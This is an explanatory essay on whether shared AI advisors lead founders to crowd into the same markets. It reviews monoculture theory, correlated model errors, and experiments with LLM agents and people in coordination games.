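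Similar strategic advice doesn't always lead to crowding, though. If a model tells every cleaner in town to differentiate, they might spread out, with one specialising in offices, another in holiday lets and a third in homes with pets. But if they all took the advice to mean a premium, eco-friendly brand, they would crowd together and nobody would offer a cheap basic clean. The study tested only which broad strategy the models chose, so its results don't distinguish between these two cases.

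Human advisors may have similar biases. The researchers compared the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". To find out whether AI makes strategies more alike, someone would have to give the same dilemmas to consultants.

### When people have a reason to stand out

Founders edit a chatbot's answers, ask again and usually want to look different from their rivals. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested how much this matters. In one experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 people wrote a 100- to 125-word pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had access to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The instructions promised some participants a bonus if their text was among the most original, and others a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

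Most participants with the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft. The first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". Participants then changed them a lot. On average across the embedding measures, the first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final texts. Studies that measure only a model's raw answers therefore overstate how similar the finished products will be.

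Editing didn't remove the effect entirely. Texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons, which used seven embedding measures under both kinds of bonus in both experiments.

The originality bonus made the AI-assisted camera pitches more diverse on six of the seven embedding measures, though they were still less diverse than pitches by people without AI. The effect on stories was mostly in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. An AI judge gave the texts written for originality somewhat lower marks for technical quality. But among pitches with the same mark, those written for originality were still more diverse, so worse writing can't fully explain the increase in diversity.

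Participants seem to have become more original mainly by using less of the AI's text. The chatbot supplied a median of 87% of the three-word sequences in the final pitches with the quality bonus, and 67% with the originality bonus. People who wanted to be original still consulted the chatbot, but extra prompting seemed to add little diversity compared with their own edits. People with more AI experience tended to keep more of its text, so experience alone may not make users' work more varied. This analysis was exploratory, so it doesn't establish what caused the difference.

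The pitch experiment is the more relevant one for business, but the researchers chose the product and let participants vary its name, audience and positioning. The results therefore apply more to duplication within a market than to the choice of market. A founder can rewrite a pitch in a few minutes, but a founder advised to start a cleaning business has to reject that idea and find another to enter a different market.

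The competition was also obvious to the participants. The story instructions for the originality group mentioned thousands of submissions and told people to stand out. Founders who consult a chatbot get no such reminder, and people in entry experiments often gave little thought to their rivals even when they knew about them.

### Personas, prompts and temperature

Providers could also vary the advice themselves. Azad and Baten built their 32 personas from five personality traits, each in one of two versions, and told the model to answer as a person with that profile. This increased the diversity ratio in eight of the nine model-task combinations. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it cut Δ from 0.33 to 0.03, which lowers the formula's cost with ten other users from 96% of γ to about 26%. With 100 other users, the cost would still be about 95% of γ, because even a small excess adds up in a large market.

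Personas added the most variety to slogans, where answers differ largely in tone. They added none to GPT-5.4's suggested uses for objects, which suggests that a new personality doesn't always lead to a new idea, so advisors with different personalities could still all recommend house cleaning.

Giving every user the same creative instruction is a different and probably weaker approach. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested five such prompts for metaphors. One cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and choose something else. Both lowered the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more answers were too unclear to classify. The prompts increased diversity much more clearly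 when the researchers measured it with embeddings, another sign that the embeddings of texts can become less similar without the texts containing many new ideas.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If temperature acted on whole ideas instead of tokens, raising T from 1 to 2 would cut cleaning's share in the earlier example from 40% to 33% and the agreement rate from 0.30 to 0.26, but cleaning would still be the most common suggestion.

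The measured effects also varied widely. Between the lowest and highest temperatures that Azad and Baten tried, the diversity ratio rose in all nine combinations, by 0.25 for Claude's slogans but by only 0.01 for GPT-5.4's object uses. Developers can't raise the temperature indefinitely, because the text becomes incoherent. *Artificial Hivemind* tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens to keep the text readable, and the answers remained very similar. According to the critique, no one has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about whether other changes would work without retraining the model.

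## Why a more accurate shared advisor can lower total welfare

Greater accuracy doesn't always make up for the drawbacks of people getting similar advice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm and still end up worse off than if both had kept their own, less accurate judgment. The proof doesn't depend on a sudden shock or a biased algorithm.

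### Two firms and one ranking

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. An applicant would be worth the same to either firm, but neither can observe that value, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. Each firm can use an algorithm or have its own employee rank the applicants. The employees make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. One firm, picked at random, hires the top applicant in its ranking. The other then hires the highest remaining applicant in its own ranking. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people hired.

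The result holds for several kinds of error. One is the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order. A larger φ therefore means greater accuracy. Suppose there are three applicants, worth 10, 5 and 0, and φ is 2 for the employees and 2.19 for the algorithm. An employee then ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire.

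| | Rival uses its employee | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its employee | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.39 | 6.19 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whether or not its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets a hire quality of 6.19, compared with 6.21 when neither does.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. The algorithm raises the expected value of the first hire from 7.14 to 7.37 but lowers that of the second from 5.27 to 5.00, because the second firm now has to take the runner-up from the same flawed ranking. When a different employee ranked the applicants for the second firm, that employee could pick out an excellent applicant the first had overlooked.

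Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either ranking is better on average than the person in second place on it. This is what makes a fresh opinion valuable.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because good applicants are then more likely to be left. In the example, an employee who picks second finds someone worth 5.27 after another employee has picked, but only 5.14 after the algorithm has.

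The proof starts with an algorithm that is no more accurate than an employee. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses that algorithm prefers its own employee. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer to use it too. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so each firm gets exactly as much when both use the algorithm as it would if it alone used an employee. By the second condition, that is less than each would get if both used employees. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used employees.

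The range of accuracy in which this happens can be narrow. In the example, it happens only when the algorithm puts the best applicant first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, sharing the algorithm makes both firms better off.

The losses are also small in most of the worked cases. Total welfare falls by 0.3% in the example above. In two examples from Kleinberg and Raghavan, it falls by about 4% when errors are normally distributed, and three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that any number of firms choosing their own advisors always achieve at least half of the best total that any choice of advisors could give. The proof requires that rankings are more often right than wrong about any two applicants and that no hire has a negative value. The second requirement can fail for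 founders, who can lose their savings. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when values can be negative, sharing an algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one.

### Two screeners reading the same documents

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiring example to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of accuracy. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms together have jobs for half of the applicants. Each firm's AI screener reads either CVs or reference letters. With either source, an applicant's score is 1 for high productivity or 0 for low, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If both screeners read the same source, they see the same noise.

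In that case, the firms fill their jobs by hiring everyone who scores above 0.5. A highly productive applicant scores above this cutoff 69% of the time, so 69% of the staff are highly productive.

If one screener reads CVs and the other reads letters, every applicant has two separate chances to clear the hiring bar. At a bar of 0.5, more people would pass than there are jobs, so the bar rises to about 1.05. A highly productive applicant falls short of it on any one source with probability 0.52, and on both with probability 0.52², or 0.27. The other 73% of highly productive applicants get jobs, so 73% of the staff are highly productive.

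Both sources are equally informative, so the four-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the screeners using different sources. A shared source could make up this difference if its noise were about 18% smaller.

### Ten founders and one viable market

The same trade-off applies when people choose a market. Suppose ten founders must choose between two markets, only one of which is viable. If each founder has an independent 70% chance of choosing the viable market, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all follow one advisor that is right 80% of the time, all ten miss the viable market 20% of the time, and its customers have no firm to buy from. The other 80% of the time, all ten crowd into that market.

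On average, eight founders enter the viable market when they follow the advisor, compared with seven when they judge for themselves. Whether that helps depends on how many founders the market can hold. Suppose it has a fixed number of places, which are assigned at random if too many founders enter, and everyone without a place earns nothing.

| Places in the viable market | Filled with separate judgments | Filled with the shared advisor |
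|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 5.79 | 4.80 |
| 8 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 8.00 |

With six places, following the advisor is each founder's best choice, whatever the others do. If the other nine follow it, a founder who joins them gets a place 48% of the time (0.8 × 6/10). A founder who ignores it has the viable market to themselves when the advisor is wrong, but still gets a place only 47.6% of the time:

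0.7 × (0.8 × 6/10 + 0.2) = 0.476

If all ten ignored the advisor, each would get a place 58% of the time. This is the same paradox as in hiring, but the loss is much larger, at 17% of the filled places. The paradox occurs in this example when the market has six, seven or eight places. With nine or ten, the founders fill more places by following the shared advisor than by judging separately. With five or fewer, a founder who knew that the other nine were following the advisor would do better to ignore it.

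### What carries over from hiring to entry

Kleinberg and Raghavan mention job candidates, budding entrepreneurs and hit songs as examples of what shared evaluations might overlook. Applying their theorem to founders' own choice of market goes beyond these examples, and some of its assumptions fit that choice better than others.

The theorem's rule that only one firm can hire each applicant is its worst fit for founders choosing a market. Once the first firm has hired someone, the second moves down the list, so two firms with the same ranking never hire the same person. But founders who decide at the same time can all enter the top-ranked market. The theorem therefore covers the harm from shared errors but leaves out the added harm from crowding. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is a closer match, because firms with a common ranking lose out when several of them interview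 the same applicant.

The theorem also assumes that each option is worth the same to everyone. That is roughly true of a market with few rivals and many customers, but a bakery is worth more to a good baker than to a good mechanic.

Firms in the model know how accurate each ranking is and that a rival may be using the same one, but founders usually know neither. They may therefore follow the advisor even in a small market where ignoring it would be more profitable, so the theorem's explanation of why people adopt it probably assumes better decisions than founders make. The welfare measure also needs changing, because the value of a hire counts fully towards the total, whereas part of a new firm's profit is taken from competitors (business stealing).

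The comparison depends most on the assumption that private judgments are independent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), co-written by one of the theorem's authors, calls this implausible because people share a culture, biases and sources of information. Suppose that half the time all ten founders take their view from the same magazine article, which is right 70% of the time. With six places, founders judging without the advisor then fill an average of 5.0, down from 5.8 with independent judgments and barely more than the 4.8 they fill with the advisor.

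### Models that make the same mistakes

Founders who consult different models would benefit from a second opinion only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using more than 350 models and two large sets of multiple-choice answers. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

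Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures. Some of this agreement may arise simply because a good model that errs is likely to choose the wrong answer closest to the right one.

Later tests also find shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A founder who follows the most common answer from several chatbots may likewise do no better than one who asks only the best chatbot.

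How often AI models all fail together also depends on the format of the question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 frontier models almost never all failed the same multiple-choice question. They did all fail some open-ended maths and coding problems, as well as some of the same science questions when they had to write their own answers. On these open-ended tasks, estimates of how often all the models would fail, based on the correlation between pairs of models, were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. "Which business should I start?" is an open-ended question, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model misses a good market.

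### When agreement helps a market and when it hurts

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what correlated decisions do to a simulated financial market. They split each trade into a part that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder that reflects everything else, such as recent trends or analysts' views. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is

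(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As with correlated entry, a larger group shrinks only the first term. Across seven models and 64 trading scenarios, the second term was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. Averaging any number of such models could therefore remove at most about half of the variance.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning and by users' ratings. Kim and colleagues also found that better models were more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but the study had only seven models, which give 21 pairs, so it could easily have missed a company effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

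Ross and colleagues then let Claude and Gemini models trade alongside simulated traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the models received an accurate signal of that value, the price tracked the true value more closely as the share of traders that were models increased. With only models trading, the average gap between price and true value was between 1.3 and 2.1.

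In another version, every model also read eight comments per round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. Adding models now made the price less accurate. With only models in the market, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all the models had done so every time with neutral comments.

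These results show how much damage shared misinformation can do, but they don't show whether more capable models make markets worse. Each simulated market contained one kind of model, and the false comments misled all the models, so the errors came mainly from what the traders read.

The favorable result in the first version also applies only partly to founders. When an asset is too cheap, every trader who buys it moves the price towards its true value, and the others can see from the higher price when to stop buying. Founders who commit before they can see one another have no such signal that a market is full.

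Feedback helps reduce crowding when choices repeat quickly, but founders rarely get to choose a market again so soon. In the freight market simulated in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents sent up to 76% of first-day requests to the same carrier, but its limited capacity and rising prices then pushed them towards others.

### When sharing is still the better choice

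A shared advisor raises welfare if it is accurate enough. With six places, the ten founders would do as well with an advisor that is right 96.5% of the time as by judging separately. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated firms that used language models to screen real résumés. Among the markets that used models, firms made the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model, and the best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those recent models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

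The size of the market can favour either shared or separate judgments. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the hiring model to many firms, where applicants get a job if at least one firm scores them highly enough. If very large errors are rare, as with a bell curve, the highest of an applicant's many scores is a good guide to quality. Separate judgments then pick almost exactly the right people, however noisy each one is, so sharing a single judgment does worse by comparison in a large market than in a small one.

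*Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) finds the opposite when errors are occasionally enormous. The highest of many scores is then mostly luck, so separate judgments select people at random, and even a mediocre shared ranking would do better. This could apply to an online market that thousands of people are considering. The people with the highest estimates of its earnings enter, so if a few estimates are always far too high, the people who made them will enter whether the market is good or bad. A shared estimate would prevent this, but it would also make the number of entrants vary more.

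With some kinds of error, independent rankings have no advantage. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that sharing a ranking has no effect under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings, so firms should use the most accurate ranking. In a case with 15 applicants and extreme errors more common than under a bell curve, the firm that hires second does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

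Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared advisor could also combine everyone's information. They simulated markets with 1,000 applicants in which firms used separate estimates, one shared estimate, or a shared average of all the separate ones. The average produced the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates, and the single shared estimate produced the worst. In hiring, averaging has the benefits of both systems because firms with the same ranking of applicants still hire different people. But founders who shared an average would get a better estimate of which market is best, and could then all enter it. The advisor would also need independent judgments to combine, which people don't supply when they ask a model what to think.

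The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concerns what people learn over time. In another simulation, 1,000 people chose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. They identified the better option less often when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups each had their own. A few early failures could put everyone off the better option, and then nobody would collect the evidence to correct the mistake. If the first three mobile bicycle repairers in a region happen to fail, a shared advisor that learns of this may steer every later founder away from a trade that would have been profitable.

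## Whether users of one model can avoid each other

Correct advice about an open market stops being correct if everyone follows it, as with the cleaners in the first section. Suppose a town has no tutors and room for five, and a model recommends tutoring to all twenty people who ask it what the town lacks.

Predicting what the others will do doesn't help if everyone reasons the same way. If all twenty conclude that the others got the same tip and so stay away, the town still has no tutors. Anyone who notices this has a reason to enter, but so do the other nineteen. The town gets its five tutors only if some of the twenty act differently from the rest. They may differ in skills or savings, for example, or each may leave the decision partly to chance, as in the equilibrium of the market entry game.

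In the two-road traffic game run by Ezaki and colleagues, the extra step made trips much longer. Each day, 50 AI agents, all running a small GPT-5.4 model, received a tip about which road had been less crowded the day before. With only the tip, the average trip took 64 minutes, close to the ideal of 60. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch. About 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, which produced the 95-minute trips mentioned earlier. Any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by taking the less crowded road, yet the crowding persisted when the researchers extended the game to 100 rounds.

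The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude and Gemini agents also avoided the tipped road more after the warning, but their trips took only about 3 minutes longer for Claude and 5 for Gemini. The GPT-5.4 agents did better with reasoning on, with trips of 70 to 75 minutes. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, did worse because its agents crowded onto one road even without the warning. So newer models that reason more may not solve the problem.

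### Matching and differing

Ballestero and colleagues use the term coordinated divergence for situations in which people gain by choosing differently from one another. In the simplest case, two players choose from the same n options and win if their choices differ. A player who picks uniformly at random matches the other with probability 1/n, whatever the other does. Two copies of an advisor that always gives the same answer to the same question match every time, so they always lose.

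Real models fall somewhere in between. To find out where, the researchers put 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 models and 301 people. One group only had to pick a valid answer. A second group won a reward for matching another participant's answer, and a third for giving a different one. The people played for a $1 bonus, while the researchers told the models that another language model was answering the same question. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions.

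The table shows how often two respondents gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Models were much better than people at matching but much worse at differing. They did respond to the instructions, since agreement between copies fell by more than half when differing was rewarded. Part of that drop probably came from telling the models to think thoroughly, which the original picking instructions didn't do. When the researchers added this to the picking instructions, copies agreed about 45% of the time.

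Suppose 100 founders chose among businesses in this way. Each would on average find 27 others with the same idea if they all used copies of one model, compared with four if they thought for themselves. The actual numbers would depend on how many suitable businesses there are, and nobody asked these models about businesses.

The models' written reasoning mostly followed the right logic. In the differing task, the models typically discussed obscure answers that another player would be unlikely to choose, but they often chose the same obscure answers as each other. When free to name any colour, they said blue 78% of the time. When they had to differ, they mostly avoided blue, but 26% of their answers were teal. The most common answer among people in that task was purple, at 12%.

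Founders who ask for a business that nobody else will think of may still get the same suggestion. If the model usually suggests repairing antique clocks, a town may get several clock repairers. This could be worse than crowding into a common trade like cleaning, because an unusual trade usually has room for fewer firms.

Results also varied widely by model. In the differing task, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the best model did worse than people. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

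### Ways to make copies differ

Using a different model from one's rivals was one of the more effective remedies, cutting agreement in the differing task from 27% to 8%. The researchers also gave each model personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants, but this helped less. Copies of the same model agreed less often when given personas, but still much more often than people did. Personas did not reduce agreement between different models.

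Raising the temperature to its maximum also reduced agreement between copies, though again not to the human level. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself reduced agreement by only two percentage points, although the models wrote more about randomising. This information should have helped more, because a copy will probably follow the same reasoning to the same obscure answer.

A more practical instruction was to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. Nearly all the models could produce long lists. Agreement between copies fell from 26% to 12% among the models in this test, and agreement between different models fell from 8% to 3%, slightly below the human rate. But copies choosing truly at random from identical lists of this length would have agreed only about 2% of the time. Models can therefore list alternatives well but are poor at choosing among them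 at random, so a founder could ask for the list and roll dice to choose from it.

A founder can benefit from choosing at random from a list even if nobody else does. When one copy of the model used the list and the other only tried to differ, they gave the same answer just 4% of the time. However, a random choice doesn't account for what the founder is good at or how much room each market has. Founders could partly correct for this by crossing off unsuitable businesses first and giving markets with more room a higher chance of being chosen.

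Another solution is to give otherwise identical players different labels. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, several small open-weight models (which anyone can download) came close to the worst possible result. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did better than the equilibrium in which both players randomise.

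If a game rewards every mismatch equally, copies of a model with identical instructions can't do better on average than choosing at random. But the experiment addressed the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which probably let the stronger models take different roles. Founders who ask a chatbot for ideas aren't numbered this way. Results were worse in larger groups. With four to six agents and three possible actions, nearly every model tested scored below the equilibrium in almost every type of game. The researchers didn't test the two frontier models in these larger groups because of the cost.

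Users of one model can also avoid each other when they receive different information. In another version of the traffic game, Ezaki and colleagues sent the warning to only five of 20 agents and plain travel times to the rest. Trips took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. The warned agents avoided the road that the others favoured, so the two groups partly balanced each other.

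GPT-6 Luna's results suggest that more reasoning is a less reliable remedy. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that more reasoning didn't make models better at matching one another either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate explanations and then chose the first option in the list. Two users who got the same list would both get that option, even if the model seemed to have weighed the alternatives carefully.

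### The El Farol problem and the minority game

In these experiments, the players usually chose once, without seeing what the others had done. Repeated games give players a record of past crowding, which they could use to spread out. The best-known example is the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe. People enjoy the bar only when it isn't too full, so each person has to predict the crowd before deciding whether to go. If everyone uses the same method and it predicts an empty bar, everyone goes and the prediction is wrong.

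Language models have had mixed results in this game. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to one another and form groups. Attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity, according to Mori and Johnson's summary. In Mori and Johnson's own experiments, agents coordinated worse than if each had chosen at random with a well-chosen probability, and larger models overfilled the bar more often. However, each group in these experiments had only three or four agents, and differences in prompts confounded the comparison of model sizes.

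The minority game reduces the problem to a choice between two sides, A and B. An odd number of players each choose a side, and those on the side with fewer players win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) used the game in *Crowded at the Frontier* to ask what the best model is worth when many competitors also have it. A share f of the players use a frontier model, and the rest use a weaker one. In each round, winners gain 1 point and losers lose 1.

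Suppose the users of the weaker model lean slightly towards one side, say A, and choose it with probability ½ + ε. The frontier model detects this and chooses B with probability q. For each player in the whole population, the weaker group adds an average of 2ε(1 − f) votes to A's lead, and the frontier group subtracts (2q − 1)f. The two sides are equally full when these amounts are equal, which happens at the threshold share

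f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. When fewer than a quarter of the players use the frontier model, B has fewer players and the model's users usually win. Above a quarter, their own choices make B crowded. A more reliable model has a lower threshold, which would be 0.18 if q were 0.95.

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether frontier users take account of one another. In the herding benchmark, they all keep following the same rule and crowd onto B. In the sharing benchmark, as many frontier users choose B as can do so without making it the majority side, and the rest of them accept a loss in that round. The table gives frontier users' average advantage over everyone else in a very large population, in points per round.

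| Share using the frontier model | Herding | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 50% | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| 90% | −0.80 | +0.22 |

The sharing benchmark is the best the group could do. Above the threshold, its advantage is 2ε/f, which doesn't depend on q because a better model can't create more room on the emptier side.

Private randomness can turn herding into sharing if each frontier user sometimes ignores the model and flips a coin. The required frequency rises with the number of users. It must be just above

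1 − 2ε(1 − f)/[(2q − 1)f]

In the example, users ignore the advice 67% of the time when half the players use the frontier model, and 96% of the time when nine tenths do. At that point, they avoid crowding mainly by not taking the advice. Ignoring it at a fixed frequency would only raise the threshold. Founders would therefore need to know how many others use the same advisor to decide how often to ignore it.

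### A pilot with eleven agents

Chong and colleagues tested these predictions in a pilot with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. In each round, the 11 agents saw the last three winning sides, along with their own recent choices and score. Each setting had only one to three runs of 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50 rounds of each run.

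The table compares the frontier agents' measured advantage with the benchmarks' prediction for a group of this size. As a control, the researchers calculated what would happen if the frontier agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd. The last column shows the results when every agent received a private random number each round.

| Frontier agents | Measured | Herding | Rule that ignores the crowd | Sharing | Measured with private random numbers |
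|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

The results fit herding much better than sharing. A single frontier agent had a small advantage, two or three had none, and six did clearly worse than the agents they outnumbered. With 11 frontier agents, each lost an average of 0.40 points per round. If they had all flipped coins, each would have lost an average of 0.25, so their reasoning left them worse off than chance.

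The threshold is much less certain. From the agents' behaviour, the researchers estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which predicts a threshold of 0.14. The measured advantage disappeared at 0.13. These values are close, but the pilot was so small that the predicted threshold could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The lone frontier agent's advantage could also be due to chance, since its standard error was 0.13.

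The control weakens the conclusion that the better model lost because it predicted the crowd too well. Six agents sharing a rule that ignores the crowd would be expected to lose nearly as much, because six out of 11 are the majority whichever side they pick. The pilot therefore shows the harm of acting alike more clearly than any benefit of being clever. Crowding is still a concern, because a shared habit would be enough to cause the loss.

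The private random numbers, meant to help the agents make different choices, didn't restore the advantage. They cut the correlation between frontier agents' choices from 0.24 to 0.01 with two agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed it with three. The loss was somewhat smaller with six frontier agents, though that result comes from a single run.

One reason may be that the agents mostly didn't use the random numbers, which the prompt left optional. If they had used the number like a coin flip, choosing A whenever it was below one half, their choices would have matched that rule every time. Frontier agents' choices matched it in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, which suggests that only about a sixth of their choices depended on the number. The experiment therefore shows that offering randomness to a model isn't enough, but it provides less evidence about what would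 happen if users actually let chance decide.

### What people do in the same games

People can spread out without randomising because they differ from one another. Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people play the traffic game in 12 groups of 20. Half the groups saw the previous day's travel times, and the other half got the tip with the warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes under both messages, which is what coin flips would produce.

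People's habits varied widely and lasted. Some people nearly always took the recommended road and others nearly always avoided it, so their choices largely offset each other. After the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people. Players in the entry experiments without AI also followed very different rules, and together they filled markets to about capacity.

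Another 240 people played in groups that included AI agents. As the agents kept avoiding the recommended road, people learned to take it. In groups of five people and 15 agents, trips averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 minutes for agents. When people estimated the share of agents in their group, their average answer was between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. They apparently adapted to the traffic without knowing what caused it.

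Founders who ignore the shared advisor might likewise do well in the markets its users neglect. But the average trip in the groups that included five people still took 71 minutes, because the agents alone were enough to overcrowd one road. The people also had 40 rounds to learn from, whereas a founder may get only one or two.

Everyone in these groups received a short public message, which differs from talking to a chatbot. I found no experiment in which people consult a language model before playing the minority game or a similar game, but two other kinds of experiment come closest.

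In one kind of experiment, people compete in a simulated market with advice from an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 107 people set prices in groups of three, where only the lowest price earned anything. Some people knew that their rivals saw the same recommendations, and others received individual ones. The recommendations averaged 55, although the equilibrium price was 10.

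Individual advice raised starting prices by about 7 points relative to no advice, though the evidence was fairly weak. Shared advice didn't raise them. Prices in both groups then fell as people undercut one another, and in an exploratory analysis, people moved away from shared advice faster. When they knew what their rivals had heard, they could see which price to undercut.

In a second experiment, 129 people chose how much to produce. As in market entry, each did better when the others held back. Advice to produce less than the equilibrium amount led to lasting underproduction and higher profits, so people will sometimes follow advice to hold back. They again responded more strongly to individual than to shared advice.

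A chatbot's main recommendation to a founder may be the same one that rivals received, but it feels individual because it comes in a private conversation and mentions the founder's own plans. Founders therefore have little reason to ask what others have heard, and may follow the advice more closely than they would a magazine article they knew everyone had read.

The other kind of experiment gives people different private recommendations. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) used the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to hold firm while the other gives way, and the worst outcome is both holding firm. Each player knew the probabilities behind the recommendations but saw only their own. Play with recommendations differed both from play without them and from the equilibrium in which players randomise. An advisor can therefore influence who gives way, although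 these recommendations came from a third party that knew about both players. A chatbot that advises each founder separately has no information about who else is about to enter unless its provider builds that in.

### How founders differ from identical agents

One advantage real founders have over copies of a model is that they know facts the model doesn't, and telling it these facts can change its answer. Different wording alone doesn't seem to add enough variety, as *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) also notes, and the weak effect of personas is consistent with this. But a persona's age and education rarely rule out a business, whereas a founder might mention an electrician's licence and a bad back, which make some businesses much more suitable than others.

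Facts about the local market, unlike skills, savings and contacts, don't lead the model to give rivals different advice, because they are the same for everyone in town. If twenty people all tell the model that their town has no tutors, each answer becomes more accurate, but the answers also become more alike. They will differ more from the answers given to people in other towns, but those people aren't competitors.

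Founders also don't follow all the advice they get. In Jo and Raghavan's writing experiments, most people with a chatbot either kept a lot of its text or used little of it. The stories of those who used little were generally about as varied as stories written without AI. If half of all founders follow the model and half ignore it, both founders follow it in only a quarter of random pairs. If those pairs agree 27% of the time and all other pairs agree 4% of the time, overall agreement is about 10%, much closer to the human rate than to the rate for copies.

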